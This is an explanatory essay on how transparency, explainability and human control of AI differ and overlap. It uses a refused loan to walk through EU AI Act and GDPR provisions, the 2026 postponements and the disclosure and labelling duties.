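# Transparency, explainability and human control of AI: how the three demands overlap and conflict

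## What is being asked of AI systems, and of whom

Laws and ethical codes demand that artificial intelligence (AI) systems be transparent, explainable and under human control, especially when organisations use them to make decisions about people. Transparency means disclosing that an organisation uses a system, what the system is for, how its makers built it and how well it works. Explainability is the capacity to give reasons for a system's output that a particular audience can understand and use. Human control is people's power to decide, review, correct or stop what a system does. In the European Union (EU), all three now have some legal force, though much of that law does not apply yet.

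### A refused loan

Suppose Ana applies for a loan on the website of a lender in the EU. Software turns her application and payment history into a score, the score falls below the lender's cut-off, and a few minutes later she gets an email refusing the loan. She might write back to ask whether the lender used a machine, why it refused her, and whether a person can look at her case again.

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. If Ana is told that a scoring system was used, she still doesn't know why she was refused. Learning the reason, such as a missed payment last spring, does not put her in touch with anyone who has the power to change the outcome. And an employee can reopen the file and confirm the refusal without knowing why the score was low. Ana wants that employee to provide human review, the re-examination of one automated decision by a person with authority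 to change it. Human oversight is broader. People who can understand, override and stop the system supervise it while it runs, whether or not anyone complains.

The lender scores applicants because lending to all of them would lose money. It receives 10,000 applications a year, and if it lent to everyone, 1,000 borrowers would default. A default costs it €5,000 and a repaid loan earns it €500, so it would earn €4.5 million and lose €5 million. For an applicant with default probability *p*, the expected profit is 500(1 − *p*) − 5,000*p* euros. This reaches zero at *p* = 1/11, or about 9%, so the average applicant, at 10%, is slightly too risky.

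So the lender refuses 2,000 people a year. Each extra defaulter it catches is worth €5,500, because it avoids a €5,000 loss and frees a place for someone who brings in €500. If *c* of the people it refuses would have defaulted, its annual result is 5,500*c* − 1,500,000 euros. Refusing 2,000 applicants at random would catch about 200 defaulters and lose €400,000. Catching all 1,000 would earn €4 million.

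The same figures look worse for Ana. Only 1,000 of the applicants would default, so even with a flawless score, at least 1,000 of the 2,000 refused would have repaid. Each defaulter who is approved adds one more to that number. Ana may well be among the refused applicants who would have repaid, and the lender will never find out, because it did not lend to her.

### The four parties

The lender licensed its scoring software from a supplier. The supplier is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Ana is the affected person, someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system. Public authorities, such as the data protection authority and the financial supervisor, have legal powers to inspect and to punish. A lender that built its own system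 would be both provider and deployer. Moving the supplier abroad would change little, because the EU's rules also cover providers who sell into the Union from outside it, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Ana deals only with the lender. She has no contract with the supplier and may not know its name. But the lender can tell her only what it knows, and much of what it knows about the software came from the supplier. If the supplier provided little information, Ana will get a limited explanation, however willing the lender is. To address this, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that the provider give the deployer a card about the system's explanations, which the deployer would use to answer the affected person. An authority is better placed than Ana because it can question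 both companies and read documents that neither would show her.

### What may lie behind a score

The word "machine" in Ana's question covers very different things. The simplest is a scorecard, a table of points. It might give an applicant 30 points for five years in the same job and take away 40 for a missed payment in the past year. Statisticians usually set the points from the records of past borrowers, and a clerk can then add up an applicant's total by hand. A scorecard is an interpretable model, which means people can see how it works by reading it.

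The lender's system is a statistical model made up of several hundred small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The system adds up the trees' outputs to estimate the probability of default. Anyone can read a single tree, but nobody can follow how they all combine, because the effect of one fact, such as a recent change of address, depends on the applicant's other facts in a great many combinations. The system is therefore a black-box model, one whose workings people cannot follow because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

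Developers train a language model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting billions of its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The lender might use one to answer customers on its website or to summarise bank statements, and some lender will eventually ask one which applicants to refuse. Such a model can also write Ana a fluent paragraph of reasons, but the fluency is no evidence that those reasons match the computation behind the refusal.

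EU legislators make a similar distinction in the technology codes for bodies that assess AI systems. The list on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, has one code for machine learning on structured data and another for generative AI. An assessor competent to examine the lender's decision trees is not automatically competent to examine its chatbot.

### Why nobody can see in

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist who studies technology, argued in 2016 that algorithms are opaque for three separate reasons: secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. All three keep Ana from getting her answer.

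The supplier regards its trees as a trade secret, and the lender does not reveal its cut-off because it fears applicants will tailor their forms to it. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, if somebody has the power to order it. But disclosure alone would not help Ana much, because neither she nor the loan officer who handles her complaint has the expertise to read several hundred trees in a computer file. They need training or someone to explain the trees to them.

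The model is so complex that even the supplier's own engineers, with full access to its files, cannot trace in their heads how Ana's particular combination of facts produced her score. They can replace the model with a simpler one, or they can use a separate method to produce an account of the output afterwards, known as a post-hoc explanation. They then have to establish whether that explanation is faithful to the model.

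People who argue about "black boxes" often confuse these causes. A law that forced the supplier to publish its code would end the secrecy but barely help Ana. A supplier can also claim that a plain scorecard is too complex to explain when it simply doesn't want to show it. The European consumer organisation BEUC complains in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who face "obscure algorithms" cannot challenge a mistaken or discriminatory decision, and that companies using such algorithms risk escaping scrutiny. This describes the harm fairly, but the remedy depends on why the algorithm is obscure.

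### The two main laws

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets disclosure duties for systems such as chatbots, and has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models. The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which come in two groups: safety-related AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment or policing (Annex III). *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so the lender's trees are too. A points table that people wrote by hand, with no learning from data, probably falls outside the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output.

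The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers any use of personal data by computer, even if the technique is just a handwritten points table. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 gives people access to information about such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision, so a lender cannot avoid these rules by buying its scores from someone else. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reads the judgment as requiring only that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and Ana can rely on the GDPR today.

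### What applies now and what the EU postponed

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted the AI part on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The resulting Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

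The Commission had first wanted to tie the new dates to the completion of technical standards, with December 2027 as a backstop for Annex III. Some guides, among them the consultancy usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, still describe such a link. The adopted text on EUR-Lex has none, only fixed dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* matches them:

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the Omnibus |
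|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; support for staff's AI literacy | Date unchanged, literacy duty softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for providers of general-purpose AI models | Date unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | General starting date, including disclosure duties for chatbots and synthetic content (Article 50) | Date unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before August 2026 | New ban; four months' grace for marking |
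| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including credit scoring | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

The legislators' stated reasons were that standards and guidance were late, that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and that companies would face higher costs without them. FPF's review in summer 2026 supports the point about authorities. By then, only a limited number of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervising the Act.

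Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. The campaign group Finance Watch had objected from the start. Its researcher Peter Norwood warned in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that a person could be "denied a loan because of a biased AI model" without knowing it. Norwood was criticizing the whole November package, including proposals to loosen the rules on data, but his warning closely fits one of the postponed duties. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system in decisions about them. That duty and the duty to design systems for human oversight (Article 14) were both postponed to December 2027. If Ana chats with the lender's language model this week, the AI Act already requires that she be told it is a machine, unless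 that is obvious, but it does not yet require the lender to tell her about the score.

Her question about reasons falls under Article 86, the right to an explanation from the deployer, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. The amendments on EUR-Lex go from Article 77 to Article 95, leaving Article 86 unchanged.

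In practice, Ana would be unwise to rely on Article 86. The right it grants covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6(2), which classifies those systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats the right as taking practical effect with the high-risk rules in December 2027. Ana's lawyer could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that legislators could have delayed it by adding it to their list of postponed provisions. That argument is reasonable, but the amended Article 111(2) weakens it. For high-risk systems already on the market when the Chapter III rules begin to apply, the Act binds providers and deployers only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this excludes every scoring system now in use from Article 86.

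Another obstacle is that Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all. On either view, Ana should base her request on the GDPR.

Article 111(2) also matters to the lender after December 2027. The exemption applies to a type and model of system, so once the supplier has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such date for systems sold to private lenders. If the supplier first sold its trees in 2025 and does not change the design, the high-risk duties may never apply to them. Suppliers retrain credit models as borrowers and the economy change, and neither the article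 nor its recital makes clear whether fitting the same design to newer data counts as a significant change.

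## Whether the three demands have distinct content

The best-known statements of AI principles, which the lender might consult to find out what it owes Ana, arrange transparency, explainability and human control in four different ways. Some of the differences are only in the headings, but others change what a company must provide before it can fairly call its system transparent.

### How the main documents divide the ground

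The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, last revised it in 2024. An expert group appointed by the European Commission also published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation in 2021. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and its relevant chapter is *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*. The framework, which NIST is now revising, is voluntary, and the other three documents do not bind companies either.

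| Document | Transparency and explainability | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | One principle that names both | Split between the principles on rights and on safety |
| UNESCO | One principle that names both | A separate principle, "Human oversight and determination" |
| EU expert group | Explainability is one of three parts of transparency | A separate requirement, human agency and oversight |
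| NIST | Two characteristics: "accountable and transparent", "explainable and interpretable" | No characteristic of its own; shutdown and intervention come under safety |

The OECD's Principle 1.3 puts two demands of different strength under one heading. Organisations should make people aware that they are interacting with AI. They should also give plain information about the "factors, processes and/or logic" behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". The lender should therefore tell Ana that software scored her, but it could argue that explaining the score isn't feasible or useful.

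The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* also defines the two words separately in its commentary. Transparency first means "disclosing when AI is being used", but it also covers how developers build, train and operate a system. Explainability means that people affected by an outcome can "understand how it was arrived at". The OECD adds that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone. UNESCO uses the same joint heading but disagrees, saying that transparency may require sharing "code or datasets" where AI seriously threatens human rights.

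UNESCO describes transparency as providing suitable information to each audience and explainability as making outcomes intelligible, but it also makes transparency depend on explanation in some cases. When a system affects someone in a way that is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk, a meaningful explanation must accompany the decision "in order for the outcome to be considered transparent". If a refused loan counts as such a decision, the refusal would not be transparent until Ana had her reasons, even if the lender published everything it knew about its model.

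The EU expert group made explainability part of transparency from the start. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project on data ethics, summarises the group's three components of transparency as traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means documenting the data, the algorithms and the decisions, so that people can later find out why a decision was wrong. Explainability covers both the technical process and the human choices around it, such as the decision to use the system. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with a machine and what its limits are. Recital 27 of the AI Act repeats this broad definition.

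NIST distinguishes the properties differently, by the question each one helps answer. Transparency covers "what happened" in the system, explainability covers "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why", including what the output means to the user. Under these definitions, Ana's request for reasons is mostly about interpretability, but machine-learning researchers usually reserve "interpretable" for readable models such as the scorecard. NIST's own usage has also changed. In an earlier draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether a system's output is enough to evaluate compliance, and interpretability to whether the output helps someone make a meaningful decision. A contract for an "interpretable" system therefore commits the supplier to very little unless it specifies whose definition applies.

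Of the three demands, human control is the one that guidelines place least consistently. The OECD lists a "capacity for human agency and oversight" among the safeguards for rights, and asks under safety that people be able to override, repair or decommission a system that misbehaves. UNESCO has a separate heading for human oversight, which states that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". It includes public oversight, such as a parliamentary inquiry, as well as supervision by individuals. Yet UNESCO puts what Ana wants, a member of staff able to "review and correct the decision", under transparency and explainability. The EU expert group likewise put the option of dealing with a human where fundamental rights require it under communication. A lender that assigned each heading to a different department could easily overlook human review.

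### Explainability as a part of transparency

The EU expert group's arrangement has plenty of support. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a teaching text from Britain's national institute for data science and AI, starts from two dictionary senses of "transparent". An object is transparent if one can see through it, and a process is transparent if people can justify and explain it because it is open to inspection. The institute applies both senses to AI, so a system that nobody can justify or explain is not transparent even if every file is public.

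Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, widen the concept further by treating explainability as one of four facets. The other three are the words, symbols and charts that carry an explanation to its audience, the knowledge the audience needs to use it, and the legal trade-offs between openness and interests such as security. They consider explainability too narrow on its own because technical work on it has drawn so little on how people explain things to each other. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they accept one or two causes out of many. A printout of how much each input contributed to Ana's score might be accurate and still not explain why the lender refused her when it had approved her sister.

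The broad definition prevents one evasion but allows another. Under a narrow definition, the supplier could publish its several hundred trees online and call the system transparent without helping anyone understand it. Under the broad one, suppose the supplier documents its data carefully and has the lender tell applicants that software will score them, but gives no reasons for any score. It has then provided traceability and communication, two of the expert group's three components. The supplier will still call the system transparent, and Ana can't tell from that word which component is missing.

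Explainability can reasonably be defined as a part of transparency. Anyone who defines it that way must still specify which part they want, and a demand for that part has its own content. For example, an applicant who asks for the reasons for a decision is not asking for documentation of the training data.

### Explanation in place of visibility

Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, reports a discussion in Singapore that led to the opposite arrangement. In that arrangement, transparency means openness to outside scrutiny across a system's whole life, and explainability means making the reasoning behind a particular outcome understandable to laypeople. Chen acknowledges that some people treat explainability as part of transparency, but separates the two because they serve different purposes and face different difficulties. Singapore's list of eleven AI governance principles has separate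 entries for transparency, explainability, and human agency and oversight, which distinguishes the three demands more clearly than any of the four documents above.

Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada separate them for a more combative reason. Writing about the draft AI Act, they argue that explanation has displaced transparency in EU law, and that companies benefit from the confusion between the two. They use "transparency" to mean visibility, where an institution releases documents or data in something close to their original form and outsiders draw their own conclusions. With an explanation, whoever holds the information decides what to include and how to present it, and outsiders have no means of checking the account.

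They point to an older case of the same substitution. The European Central Bank, under pressure to be more open, wrote in its annual reports that transparency meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, while it resisted giving access to the raw material. Complex AI gives companies a better excuse than the bank had, since a person who looks inside a large model may understand nothing. Post-hoc explanation techniques let a company offer understanding while keeping the model closed. Two such techniques, applied to the same refusal, may identify different inputs as decisive, and the company that wants to defend the refusal usually chooses which one to use.

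Busuioc, Curtin and Almada argue that raw disclosure can help ordinary people even if they don't read the files themselves. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups can read them and publicise problems, as they have long done with government documents. Ana may never open the supplier's files, but she could benefit if a statistician did and found that the trees penalise people for moving house.

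The displacement argument fits public authorities better than private lenders. Citizens had rights of access to government documents long before AI, so a ministry that answers a request with a tidy explanation instead of the documents takes something away from them. Nobody had a general right to inspect a private lender's scoring model, so an explanation adds to what Ana had. Legislators also changed the Act after the argument was published. The final version gives people a way to complain to the supervising authority, which the draft lacked, and contains the right to an explanation in Article 86. It also preserves visibility for authorities, which can demand documentation and sometimes source code but must keep them confidential. The argument still holds for the public, which gets descriptions written by providers and hardly any original material.

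Whatever one thinks of the politics, their argument also implies that explainability and transparency are different demands. If a company can give more explanation in order to show less, it is replacing transparency with explanation, which is possible only if the two differ.

### Are both only means to an end?

Another view is that the argument over definitions hardly matters, because people want transparency and explanations only so that someone answers for decisions and they can be corrected. NIST comes close to this when it writes that "Accountability presupposes transparency", and UNESCO calls transparency and explainability "often essential preconditions" for protecting rights. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada agree that transparency is valuable for what it makes possible. They argue that information has no effect until a court, a parliament or a newspaper takes it up, asks questions and can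 impose consequences.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the researcher Josh Cowls gave this view its best-known form in 2019. They compared six sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found that most fitted the four traditional principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and act justly. They added a fifth, "explicability", which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Explicability supports the other four, because people must understand something of what a system does to judge whether it does good or harm, and must know who is responsible for any harm to put it right. The EU expert group made explicability one of its four ethical principles.

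Either half of "explicability" can easily be met without the other. The lender can name its head of credit as the person responsible for every refusal, even though nobody can follow the trees. An anonymous programmer could post a scoring formula online that is simple enough for a schoolchild to work through, with nobody answerable for its mistakes. Ana would have to ask different people how the decision was made and who is responsible for it, and a satisfactory answer to one question would not settle the other. The term is a useful reminder to ask both, but a contract or statute would have to state them as separate requirements.

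The philosopher Scott Robbins also criticized the principle in 2019, on different grounds. He argued that the need for an explanation depends on the decision's setting and the harm it may do, not on what kind of thing made it. If the lender used a language model to sort incoming post by department, nobody would need reasons for the sorting, yet a rule that all AI must be explicable would forbid this harmless use. A loan refusal calls for reasons whether a black-box model, a points table or a clerk produced it. This seems right, and it means that a demand for explanation should first specify the decisions it covers. A demand covering "all AI systems" would needlessly include the post sorting and miss the clerk's loan refusals.

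Robbins's second, more ambitious argument is that requiring explicable AI would make AI pointless. An explanation is useful only if the person who receives it can tell acceptable grounds from unacceptable ones. In the lender's case, an employee who sees that Ana's missed payment lowered her score must already know that missed payments are a proper reason to refuse credit. But if people already know which grounds are acceptable, they could write them down as rules and have an ordinary program apply them.

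Robbins's argument does not hold for every system, because someone can know that a ground is legitimate without knowing how much it should count. The employee can recognise missed payments as a fair consideration, and a religious surname as an unfair one, with no idea how to weigh a missed payment against six years in the same job. The lender learns the weights from past borrowers, and people check the grounds. An explanation can also expose a factual error, such as a payment that the bank recorded against the wrong customer, which people can spot without a theory of creditworthiness. The argument does hold for systems whose grounds nobody can assess even after seeing them. If the trees relied on a combination of 40 inputs that meant nothing to anyone, telling the employee about it would not help.

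Another weakness of the claim that transparency and explanation are only means is that the ends differ. Suppose the refusal is correct and Ana does not intend to contest it. She may still want the reason so that she can clear a debt before she applies again. This gives her more control over her finances but none over the lender's system. Many people would also say that an institution owes reasons to someone it turns away, even if the reasons will change nothing. No experiment could settle that moral claim, but a theory that omits it does not fully explain why people are angry when they get a two-line refusal.

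Neither transparency nor explanation is always necessary for accountability. An authority could send a lender a thousand pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and fine it if it refused one sex more often, without seeing the lender's model or being told how it works. Even if transparency and explanation always served the same purpose, they would still be separate demands, just as a car's mirrors and brakes both help prevent collisions but have to be checked separately.

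### Meeting one demand and failing another

A clearer test for distinct content is to look for cases in which an organisation fully meets one demand and fails another. Three demands give six possible claims that one guarantees another, such as the claim that transparency guarantees explainability, and four cases are enough to refute all six.

| Case | Transparency | Explainability | Human control |
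|---|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a language model's weights with full documentation; the company running it can switch it off | Met | Fails | Met |
| A lender keeps its model secret and automatically sends each applicant a true, clear reason | Fails | Met | Fails |
| A manager can halt a secret model that nobody understands | Fails | Fails | Met |
| A lender publishes a readable scorecard and lets a program apply it with nobody involved | Met | Met | Fails |

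When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, test it and take it apart. Weights alone are not full transparency, because they do not reveal what the model learned from or how well it performs, so the case also includes documentation. Even with both, Ana does not know why the model recommended refusing her, because nobody can read the reason off from billions of numbers.

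With the secret model, Ana gets a letter saying that a missed payment in March took her below the cut-off and that she would have passed without it. The letter doesn't mention software, so she knows what to fix but nothing about the system used to assess her. The explanation must also be true, but Ana cannot tell a faithful reason from one that the lender chose because it sounds respectable. Neither can anyone else who has not examined the model. Explainability does not require Ana to see inside the model, but someone independent must be able to if the explanation is to be trusted. On this central point, the complaint by Busuioc, Curtin and Almada is sound.

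A manager doesn't need to understand a lending model to halt it. If a model that normally refuses about one applicant in five starts refusing three in five, the manager can decide to suspend it from the refusal count alone, before anyone discovers that a data feed has been recording every salary as zero. But to judge whether the model was wrong to refuse a particular applicant, the manager would need some idea of what the score was based on.

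In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When families tried to challenge the results, officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly cited its output as the justification. People were involved in the process, but they had no basis for correcting the output.

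Ana can use the published scorecard to add up her own points. She sees that the program deducted 40 for a missed payment, and she knows she paid on time. The system is open and simple enough for her to find the exact error, but she has nobody to show it to. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions cover this scorecard too, so EU data protection law already treats a readable model as no substitute for human involvement.

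The cases also show that no two of the demands together guarantee the third. The published weights come with disclosure and an off switch but no reasons, while the scorecard comes with disclosure and reasons but no human control. If the lender with the secret model added an employee who could overturn refusals, Ana would have reasons and human review but no transparency.

The argument so far concerns only what the demands mean. In practice, the letter and the lost manager both suggest that an organisation cannot meet any one demand well without the others, and EU law reflects that dependence.

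### Where the demands meet in Article 13

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is headed "Transparency and provision of information to deployers" (European Commission, *Article 13*, text as of 27 July 2026, after the Omnibus). Like the other high-risk rules, it does not yet apply to credit scoring. Its first paragraph requires providers to make a system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The system must also be transparent enough for the lender and the supplier to meet their other obligations. These include the lender's duty to put competent people in charge of human oversight and the supplier's duty to design the system so that such people can do their work (Article 14).

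So disclosure enables interpretation, which enables oversight. The instructions for use that the supplier must provide follow the same order. They cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, then any capacity to explain its outputs, and then the measures for human oversight, including technical aids to interpretation. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to the article's general duty, two of the items on capabilities and the item on oversight, so one piece of software can count towards all of them.

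A single sentence can help meet all three demands. Suppose the supplier states in its instructions that scores are unreliable for applicants with less than a year of credit history. With this sentence, the supplier discloses how well its system works. A loan officer who sees eight months of history in Ana's file can interpret her score by giving it less weight. The officer also has a reason to set the score aside and assess her by hand. Without the sentence, the officer could still legally override the score but would have no particular reason to do so.

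The overlap is narrower than Article 13's heading suggests, because the article requires the supplier to inform the lender and gives Ana nothing directly. A supplier could comply fully even if the lender did not answer Ana's email. Article 50 covers chatbot notices, and Article 86 covers explanations of individual decisions.

The word "interpret" is also ambiguous. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada found that the draft, whose wording was nearly the same, allowed at least three readings. On the least demanding, the supplier tells the lender how to read a score and warns of known biases, which requires a few pages of manual. On the second, the supplier explains how the system arrives at its results, which requires an explanation tool in the software. On the most demanding, the supplier gives the lender the decision logic itself, which means handing over the trees. Since providers of credit-scoring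 systems assess their own compliance, the supplier will be the first to choose a reading, and it has strong commercial reasons to prefer the manual.

Technical standards may eventually narrow that choice. European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-3, subtitled "Transparency and human oversight". It covers terminology, requirements and guidance for both, in any sector, and is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, according to its entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). ISS approved a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard unchanged. Once the EU cites a standard of this kind in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching parts of the AI Act.

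Covering the two subjects together makes engineering sense because the people who supervise a system work from the information its provider supplies. The title omits explainability, which suggests that the drafters see it as serving both. The risk is that a supplier that has written an excellent manual will treat the oversight requirement as met too, even though the manual does not show whether the lender's staff have the time or the authority to overrule a score.

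### A sorting test

When someone demands that an AI system be "transparent" or "explainable", the label matters much less than who is asking, what they want to receive or be able to do, and how they plan to use it.

Suppose four parties each ask the lender to make its credit scoring more transparent. A consumer group wants to know how often the system refuses people who would have repaid, so that it can warn the public. This is a request for transparency in the narrow sense, and performance figures would meet it. Ana wants to know what to change before she applies again. Although she asks for transparency, she needs an explanation, and performance figures would not help her. A loan officer wants to know when to distrust a score. The officer needs information and some explanation, but the purpose is human oversight, so the lender should also check that the officer is free to act on them. The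 financial supervisor wants to establish whether the system discriminates. The supervisor may need data and access that would mean nothing to Ana and that the supplier would never give the consumer group.

A demand's purpose also becomes clear when a response looks generous but doesn't serve it. If the lender flawlessly explained to Ana a refusal based on someone else's debt, she would still need an employee who could correct the record.

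## What to tell the public

Most people who want to know about the lender's scoring have no contract with the lender and no power to inspect its software. The main ways the lender and its supplier can inform them are to post a notice that AI is in use, label the content it generates, enter the system in a public register, and publish documentation of the model. More detailed disclosures take more effort to understand.

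### Notices that AI is in use

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system lets them adjust how much they trust it. A customer who knows they are talking to a chatbot can double-check its answers about interest rates or ask for a member of staff. But this kind of notice doesn't show how well the system works.

Article 50 of the AI Act sets four disclosure duties, two for providers and two for deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

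| What the AI does | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacts directly with people | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The interaction is obviously with AI |
| Generates or alters images, audio, video or text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing; changes that are not substantial |
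| Recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric traits | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | None beyond the crime exception |
| Produces deepfakes, or text informing the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for; lighter rules for art and satire |

All four duties have an exception for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself.

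The chatbot on the lender's website falls under the first duty. Its provider must build in a notice that appears by the start of the conversation. The European Commission does not accept a line in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", or a general banner like "Services on this website use AI" as sufficient notice. The exception for obvious cases applies only where an average member of the audience would have "almost no doubt left", so a customer helpdesk chatbot will rarely qualify. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including financial advice and complaints handling. If Ana spends half an hour arguing with the chatbot about her refusal, it should remind her that it is an AI.

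The scoring trees are outside this duty because the Commission excludes "backend decision-support systems" whose output people see without being able to interact with the system. Whether the duty covers the refusal email depends on how it is produced. If a language model writes and sends it, Ana should get a notice. She need not get one if an employee properly reviews the draft and sends it, or if the email is a fixed template with her name filled in, which isn't AI. Article 50 can therefore require the lender's supplier to reveal that a machine wrote the email while leaving Ana unaware that a machine made the decision.

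The GDPR partly fills this gap. When the lender collects applicants' data, Articles 13 and 14 require it to tell them about any solely automated decisions with serious effects and give meaningful information about the logic involved. Companies usually put this information in their privacy policies.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will also have to use their privacy policies to state what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in making decisions that could significantly affect people. They must also list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds where a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. The duty is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because it covers a score that a loan officer merely relies on. It also applies to any computer program, including a simple points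 table. But the policy only has to describe categories, so an Australian Ana would not learn from it why the lender refused her.

A loan applicant might not read a privacy policy. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 participants to sign up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Nearly all the participants missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. People applying for a loan have more at stake, and some may read more carefully, but they would have to read far more carefully for a privacy policy to be a good way to reach them.

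Organisations may also disclose nothing. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. For a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer without a notice might have no such tool, might have interpreted the definition to exclude its tool, or might be ignoring the law. Australia similarly leaves organisations to make the first judgment about whether an effect is significant.

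### Labels on generated content

A label shows readers where a piece of content came from, but not whether it is true. A labelled picture of a flooded street may illustrate a real flood, and a genuine photograph with a false caption needs no label.

Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in their output, such as a watermark (a pattern embedded in the content) or metadata attached to the file. The marks must be detectable in practice, so providers must also make sure that people can get a tool to detect them. Deployers must add a label that people can see or hear, but only to deepfakes and certain published text.

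If a language model drafts Ana's refusal letter, the model's provider has to mark the text, but the lender does not have to label it, because the letter is not a publication on a matter of public interest. The score needs no mark because the Commission excludes short sequences of numbers from the marking requirement, along with source code and messages that only machines read.

The exception for reviewed text is broad. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article about consumer credit without a label if an editor checks its substance and a named person or company takes legal responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a spelling or grammar check is not enough. The exception makes sense if the aim is to have somebody answer for what the public reads, but it means readers can't assume that unlabelled text was written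 by a human. People who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes don't have to label them, and content from before August 2026 doesn't have to be marked retrospectively.

The Omnibus gave older generative systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so all four duties now apply in full. In the Commission's interpretation, the exemption that may keep the lender's existing trees outside the high-risk rules does not affect Article 50. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

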